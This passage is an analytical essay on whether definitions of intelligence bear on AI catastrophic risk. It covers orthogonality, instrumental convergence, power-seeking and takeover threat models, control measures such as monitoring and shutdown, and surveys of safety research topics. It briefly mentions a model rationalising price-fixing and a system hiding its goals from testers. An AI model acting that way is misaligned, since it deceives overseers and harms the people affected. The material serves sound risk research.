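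*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the orthogonality thesis more directly. It argues that an intelligent system needs values to decide what deserves its attention, because no system can examine every possibility. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences of moves. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers to a question. Animals narrow their options using evolved values. Language models use patterns from human text, which contain human values as well as facts. A language model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would not propose using people as raw material, because hardly anything in its training makes that a plausible continuation. A machine that cared only about paperclips would lack this guidance and could not finish listing the obstacles to its plan,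 such as rust, termites and nesting birds.

This is a good argument against a machine that weighs every possibility, but a dangerous machine would not have to do that. Chess programs cannot examine 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, yet they beat every human by searching selectively. A paperclip maximiser could learn which obstacles usually matter and ignore the nesting birds. The argument from training text is stronger, but it concerns which plans a model tends to produce, not which goals an intelligent system can have. That tendency also has limits, as Claude Fable 5 showed when it rationalised price-fixing.

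### The objection from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), an essay influenced by the philosopher Nick Land, also accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not make a machine moral. It denies only that people should expect a self-improving machine to stay committed to something as trivial as paperclips. The essay argues that competition among self-improving agents favors those that value intelligence itself, keeping their options open, and understanding more of the world. Competition would then turn the sub-goals of instrumental convergence into final goals.

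Keeping a trivial goal also has a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human label for pieces of bent wire. A machine whose understanding of physics kept changing would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip, while its rivals pursued aims that fitted their new understanding better. The essay uses human history as weak evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows. People evolved drives for food, mates and status, and some of them went on to build the Large Hadron Collider. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument, comparing an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which will eventually fall over.

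How much this disadvantage matters depends on its size and on how long competition lasts. A paperclip maximiser can put everything into growth while it has rivals and start making paperclips after it has won. If remembering and updating its goal still made it grow one part in a million more slowly per round than an otherwise identical rival, the rival would need about 690,000 rounds to become twice as large. One of them might have gained a decisive advantage for some other reason long before then. If the slowdown were 1% per round, the rival would be twice as large after about 70 rounds.

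The essay treats such an early victory as the strongest objection. A machine with a trivial goal would have to win only once if it could then prevent any rival from arising. The essay argues that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its own copies and prepare for threats it couldn't predict, and that greater intelligence would help with all three. The winner would therefore have a reason to become more intelligent, but its goal could still be to make paperclips.

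Other critics said the essay misunderstood the thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states a strong form, that creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve the goal. For example, if aliens paid people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. One critic argued that even this strong form concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, not what would emerge from competition. Accepting it therefore doesn't require denying that competition favours some goals over others. The essay had already drawn this distinction between "logical" and "empirical" orthogonality, so the two sides agree on more than its title suggests.

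The essay also argues that it is contradictory for a machine to be reflective enough to conquer its rivals but fail to notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter answered that the machine could notice this and not care, just as people keep many values that they know evolution gave them. Another commenter pointed out that ants do very well without much intelligence, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt.

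The essay names results that would count against its argument, such as capable models that kept their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changed. That makes it more useful than a dispute about imaginary minds. But even if the essay is right, it offers little reassurance, because a machine that wanted ever more intelligence could use as much energy and land as one that wanted paperclips. The essay itself says that a real superintelligence might be indifferent to human survival, and it does not argue that peaceful coexistence is likely.

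### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people need to define intelligence before they worry about catastrophic risk. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. They note that humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees won none, so something real separates the two species even if nobody can define it. They use "intelligence" as a label for the ability to predict and steer the world, whatever process inside the machine produces it.

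They are right that a machine could kill people without meeting anyone's definition of intelligence. But people can see a forest fire, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence, so the case for worrying about one depends on an argument, and an ambiguous word can hide a gap in an argument. The remedy is to leave the word out:

1. Capability: some AI system will be able to cause a catastrophe that people cannot reverse.
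2. Disposition: the system will tend to act in ways that cause it, in circumstances it is likely to meet.
3. Opportunity: the system will meet those circumstances with the access and resources it needs, and nobody will stop it in time.
4. A catastrophe will therefore happen.

This version avoids Müller and Cannon's charge because it depends only on whether reflecting on its goals would change what the system did, not on whether the system could reflect on them. It also does not require a machine that is better than people at everything, since Dung notes that superiority in a few strategically important areas might be enough. The second premise covers a system that seeks power, one that pursues a task recklessly and one that obeys a murderous user. The orthogonality thesis supports this premise only by answering the objection that a sufficiently capable system could not have such a disposition.

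People who are unsure of the premises can estimate a probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones are true. Suppose someone puts capability at 50%, disposition at 20% and opportunity at 30%. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%. Someone who thinks a system with the first two would probably create its own opportunities might raise the last figure to 90%, which makes the risk 9%. As in this invented example, people who agree about a system's abilities and aims can still disagree about the danger.

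### Power as the missing step

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about opportunity. In *AI as normal technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the concept of intelligence has confused the debate and that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and technology allow them to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, perhaps indefinitely. They describe the feared sequence as greater capability leading to greater power, which then leads to loss of control.

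People could interrupt this sequence at either step. Those who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure that it would not use that power against people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the hopeful version of this the "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but humanity survives because the AI shares human values. They doubt this story, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of relying on alignment, and would rather keep capable systems from gaining so much power. They recommend giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit.

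Replacing "intelligence" with "power" makes the argument clearer because it separates what a system can do from what people let it do. But the change in wording does not show that people can keep a capable system from gaining power. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor holds that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the real world. Some of those choices are mistakes, however, like the configuration error that left Anthropic's models online during security tests. A system good at hacking or persuasion could also use a small amount of access to gain more.

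### Which premises still need evidence

The evidence for capability is the strongest, at least for single skills such as hacking. An irreversible catastrophe would probably require a system to combine many skills over a long period, including in the physical world, while people tried to stop it. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either of two relevant skills, forecasting political events and persuading others to act against their own interests. Forecasts are easy to score, but persuasion is harder to test because ethical experiments cannot expose participants to serious losses. In one study Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, some participants stood to lose only a £20 bonus, which would go to charity. That is weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade an engineer to sabotage a power station.

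The evidence on dispositions is more mixed. Thorstad argues that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to what the catastrophic argument requires, and that many involve very simple systems. Any current language model, he says, can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. But a model that can explain a mistake may still make it, and the incidents that Anthropic investigated involved advanced models, though they were evidence of recklessness rather than lasting goals. As Thorstad acknowledges, a system with lasting goals of its own would have a reason to hide them, so the lack of direct evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a system that could not deceive its testers. Researchers would learn more by following the same system through further training and months of use to see whether its aims stay fixed, broaden or drift.

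Opportunity may be the easiest premise to investigate, because much of the evidence concerns people and institutions that already exist. A company can record which systems its agents can reach, how often they get access by mistake and how long it takes to notice each mistake. A hospital could disconnect its agents without warning during a drill and time how long its staff needed to take over. If the staff could not manage without the agents, being able to switch them off would give the hospital little control in an emergency.

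## Whether definitions steer what safety researchers work on

A researcher who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe could study what systems can do, how they tend to behave, or how much access people give them. The researcher's definition of intelligence might influence this choice. Testing whether it does requires evidence about what people publish, fund and believe.

Definitions could steer research through logic, because some problems make sense only under some definitions. For example, a system's objective can be misspecified only if the system has one. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* makes a strong claim of this kind. It draws on a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines could come to dominate people, and concludes that existential risk is inherent in how people conceive of AI, however people use it.

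Definitions may also influence research through the tests based on them, since people can compete to raise their scores and may neglect whatever the tests leave out. Funders and laboratories could also play a part. If they adopt a definition's vocabulary, people who want grants or jobs have a reason to describe their work in those terms, even if they think of intelligence differently.

### What safety researchers publish

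Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found few papers on agents that seek power or resist correction, though one would expect many if the field followed the logic of the objective-based definition. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for AI papers that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and added papers linked to 11 influential ones. They screened nearly 2,800 papers, kept 383 and sorted those into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with existential risk and with agents that rewrite their own code, bypass their reward signal or resist correction. Papers on agents whose goals differ from people's preferences mostly fell into the fourth-largest group.

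These rankings partly reflect the search. Searching for "robust" brings in papers on noisy data, and a review of mainly peer-reviewed work misses most of the preprints and forum posts in which people discuss power-seeking. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) therefore added papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025. The most common risk in this larger collection was "system misspecification", which mostly covered poor modelling choices, overfitting and unreliable benchmarks rather than misspecified objectives. Instrumental goals were now among the most frequent specific topics in papers about monitoring AI systems.

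*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports the largest count. A language model classified the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, identifying 2,182 safety papers and assigning each a main topic.

| Main topic | What the researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 | 34.9% |
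| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people want | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make a model withstand deliberately misleading inputs | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and outputs | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems whose work is hard for people to check | 113 | 5.2% |
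| Agent foundations | Develop the theory of agents and their goals | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead their overseers | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities that could cause serious harm | 11 | 0.5% |
| All other topics | | 175 | 8.0% |

The objective-based definition matters most directly to agent foundations, which accounts for fewer than one paper in fifty. More than half of the papers are on interpretability and red-teaming, and researchers can do either without deciding what intelligence is. A red team that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin has found a problem whether intelligence means achieving goals, adapting or understanding.

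In addition, a definition can influence only people who work out its implications. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. People who barely know the argument are unlikely to have chosen their research because of it.

The definition of "safety" does affect the counts. Silva and Oduro follow the leading AI companies' usage and put work on the robustness of narrow systems in a separate category, so they would not have counted much of the largest group in the 2025 review as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that including every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. Someone deciding whether to fund work on noisy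 medical data will probably ask whether the project counts as safety research, but may never ask what intelligence is.

Counting topics can also hide differences in what people ask about the same topic. In the 2026 comparison, both AI ethics and AI safety researchers worried about models that nobody can understand. Ethics researchers asked whether people turned down by an automated system would get an explanation they could act on. Safety researchers more often asked how a model's internal mechanisms work, so that people could monitor and control it. Different definitions of intelligence might similarly lead one interpretability researcher to look for goals inside a model and another to look for what it has learned since release. None of these reviews recorded which definition a paper's authors held, so they cannot test this.

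### Tests, funding and vocabulary

*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) argues that defining intelligence as maximising reward has been very productive because it gives researchers a clear score to improve. But Holtman thinks it has also narrowed the debate about alignment by drawing attention away from designs that combine reward with something else. In his example, a system that chooses which advertisement to show could use hand-written rules to remove the illegal ones, such as gambling advertisements aimed at minors, and then pick the most profitable of the rest. Engineers have known how to build such a filter for decades, but Holtman expects that a machine-learning researcher asked for a law-abiding system would instead propose a project to make neural networks translate the law into rules automatically. He attributes this to fashion, since writing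 rules by hand has little prestige, so the definition is at most part of the explanation.

Some researchers want definitions to guide research. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that a definition of the field's goal should provide a clear measure of progress and help researchers identify useful steps towards it. They propose replacing AGI as the goal with an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns. They think this goal favours systems that learn from unlabelled data and build models of the world, though a researcher could accept the definition and still pursue other methods.

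Safety researchers prefer to study things they can score. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers used automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers, while only about 1% of safety papers studied people and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. This fits the idea that measurement shapes research, but the measures often don't depend on a definition of intelligence. For example, counting how many attacks get past a filter requires only a definition of a successful attack.

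The institutional route has the best-documented mechanism. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how one influential safety community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It describes a typical path into the community, in which a student joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a technology company and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. Money also helped to spread its ideas. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, but the community continued.

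Ahmed and colleagues trace the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to concern about the distant future and human extinction. Someone could hold these commitments under any definition of intelligence. But a student who learns about extinction from Bostrom also learns to think of intelligence as skill at achieving goals, so it is hard to separate the definition's influence from that of the commitments.

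Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, show that vocabulary and collaboration go together. They used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers into safety, ethics or a mixture, then mapped who had written together. By their measure, 83% of collaborations stayed within one community, though about half of the researchers with at least two papers had mixed the two vocabularies in their work. People may choose collaborators who already think as they do, in which case vocabulary would reflect the division rather than cause it. *What holds AI safety together*, another study of co-authorship, describes safety research as a "trading zone" where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power without giving up their autonomy. That autonomy makes it less likely that any one institution could impose a definition on the rest.

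Silva and Oduro point out that the leading developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and they expect these frameworks to influence which evaluations people build and fund. Yet they found only 11 conference papers mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Companies may do such work without submitting it to conferences, or their frameworks may influence academics less than Silva and Oduro expect.

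### Five researchers compared

If definitions determined what researchers worry about, those with similar definitions should have similar worries. The comparison below uses the five researchers' own stated positions.

| Researcher | Intelligence as | Main stated worry |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Acting in ways that one can expect to achieve one's objectives | Machines with fixed objectives that differ from what people want |
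| Richard Sutton | The computational part of the ability to achieve goals | Not AI taking control, which he thinks people should prepare for without fear |
| Yann LeCun | Learning to exceed humans at anything important | A vague goal of human-like generality that confuses debate and slows progress |
| Pei Wang | Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | People treating machines that learn their values from experience as if their behaviour were fixed in advance |
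| Yoshua Bengio | Acquiring and using knowledge | Superintelligent agents that people cannot control |

Sutton uses McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which differs little from Russell's. But Russell wants to redesign AI so that people keep control, whereas Sutton argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this without fearing it. Both expect very capable machines that pursue goals. They disagree about whether it would be bad for such machines to take over, which can't be settled by defining intelligence.

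Russell and Bengio define intelligence differently, yet both fear losing control of highly capable agents. Bengio and Omohundro co-wrote, with Hendrycks and others, a definition of AGI that leaves out autonomous agency, which is central to Omohundro's argument for instrumental convergence. Presumably both men wanted a way to measure progress towards human-level AI and did not expect the definition to express all their concerns.

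LeCun and Wang both emphasise adaptation, and neither treats a machine takeover as his main concern. According to Field, LeCun puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero. His definition could have contributed to this view, but so could his opinion of current technology. Five well-known people are also a poor sample. They can show that a definition doesn't determine a person's worries, but not that it has no effect on them.

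Surveys cover more people but ask less exact questions. Field gave all his respondents the same definition of AGI, as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They still tended to divide into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 3.7 on whether advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, while academics averaged 3.4. The gap was wider on whether people could always turn off a badly behaved system, where safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. The definition specified what AGI could do but not whether it would have goals, so respondents could still fill that gap with their own ideas of intelligence.

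The survey by Højer and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, though it had no questions about safety. They checked whether researchers' goals, such as adding to scientific knowledge or creating intelligent technology, were related to the criteria of intelligence they chose, and found no significant relationship. However, only about 49 respondents (16%) wanted to create intelligent technology, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. The most popular criteria cannot explain why people work on different things, because nearly everyone chose them.

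### When safety concerns change the definition

Concern about safety can also change how researchers define intelligence. Holtman notes that AI researchers have long urged one another to extend or abandon their model of intelligence, usually because they thought it was holding back progress. Increasingly, he writes, they do so because of alignment. He cites Russell's call to move the field's foundations away from reward maximisation, and a proposal by Dafoe and colleagues to treat intelligence as deeply social, which would shift research towards cooperation. Concern about safety does not always lead to a new definition, however. He also mentions that Amodei and colleagues called for work on open safety problems without asking for new foundations.

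Holtman offers examples rather than a count, but later work supports him. Bengio's separation of intelligence from goals is useful mainly because he wants to build a system that has intelligence without goals. In such cases, definitions would correlate with safety work, but it would be easy to conclude wrongly that the definition led to the worry, when the worry came first. The older motive of speeding up progress also survives, since it is the chief reason Goldfeder and colleagues want a new definition.

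### Values in the concept of intelligence

Some critics think the choice of definition matters less than the values already built into the word "intelligence". In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave argues that people have long used claims about intelligence to justify ruling over others, and that equating intelligence with dominance encourages fear of superintelligence. Someone taught that the cleverest are entitled to rule might well expect a cleverer machine to take charge. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a related argument in 2024. According to Silva and Oduro's summary, Gebru and Torres trace much of the safety movement's intellectual origins to eugenics and its ideas about IQ.

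An idea's origins do not determine whether it is useful now. Statisticians still use correlation, which the eugenicist Francis Galton helped to develop. The criticism is stronger when it identifies something that current researchers overlook. Silva and Oduro found that of 2,182 safety abstracts, only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that they classified most work on social bias as ethics from the start, so they also checked how researchers described racial harm in papers from any category. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others had found that filters for toxic language, which are meant to make models safer, harm speakers of African American English.

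This is good evidence that the field overlooks certain harms, but it has more to do with what researchers count as "safety" than with how they define "intelligence". A team could adopt Wang's definition and still not test its filter on different dialects.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that pursuing AGI worsens several obstacles to setting good research goals, and ask who gets to decide what the field is for. They would rather have many specific scientific, engineering and social goals. Goldfeder and colleagues also want to drop AGI, but they would replace it with another single goal, so the two proposals would lead to different research.

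One reply to all these critics is that much safety work, most clearly interpretability and misuse prevention, would continue unchanged under any definition. The topic counts support this reply, but it does not fully answer the criticism about values, because a red team still has to decide whose harm to look for.

### How to find out

A better test could build on Field's survey, which randomly assigned respondents one of four passages about AI and asked for their opinions before and after reading. A similar experiment could assign definitions of intelligence, then ask each person to divide a research budget among safety problems. Suppose 40% of those who read an objective-based definition gave the most money to work on agents that resist correction, compared with 30% of those who read an adaptation-based one. The study would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting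 that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At Field's response rate of 10%, the researchers would have to invite about 7,000 people.

How people divide an imaginary budget is weak evidence of what they will work on, so the researchers should also follow people over time. Programmes that train new safety researchers could randomly vary the definition of intelligence in their introductory reading and record what participants were working on two years later. An effect on work about agents' goals but not on interpretability would suggest that the definition influenced participants through its logical implications. To test whether influence comes through measurement, the researchers could record people's definitions before a new benchmark appeared and see whether people with different definitions started working on it at the same rate.

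Sudden changes in funding would help test how much institutions influence what safety researchers work on. After a collapse like that of the FTX Future Fund, a study could compare researchers who lost grants with similar researchers who had other support. If those who lost grants changed topics but kept their definitions of intelligence, funding influenced their work more than their definitions did.
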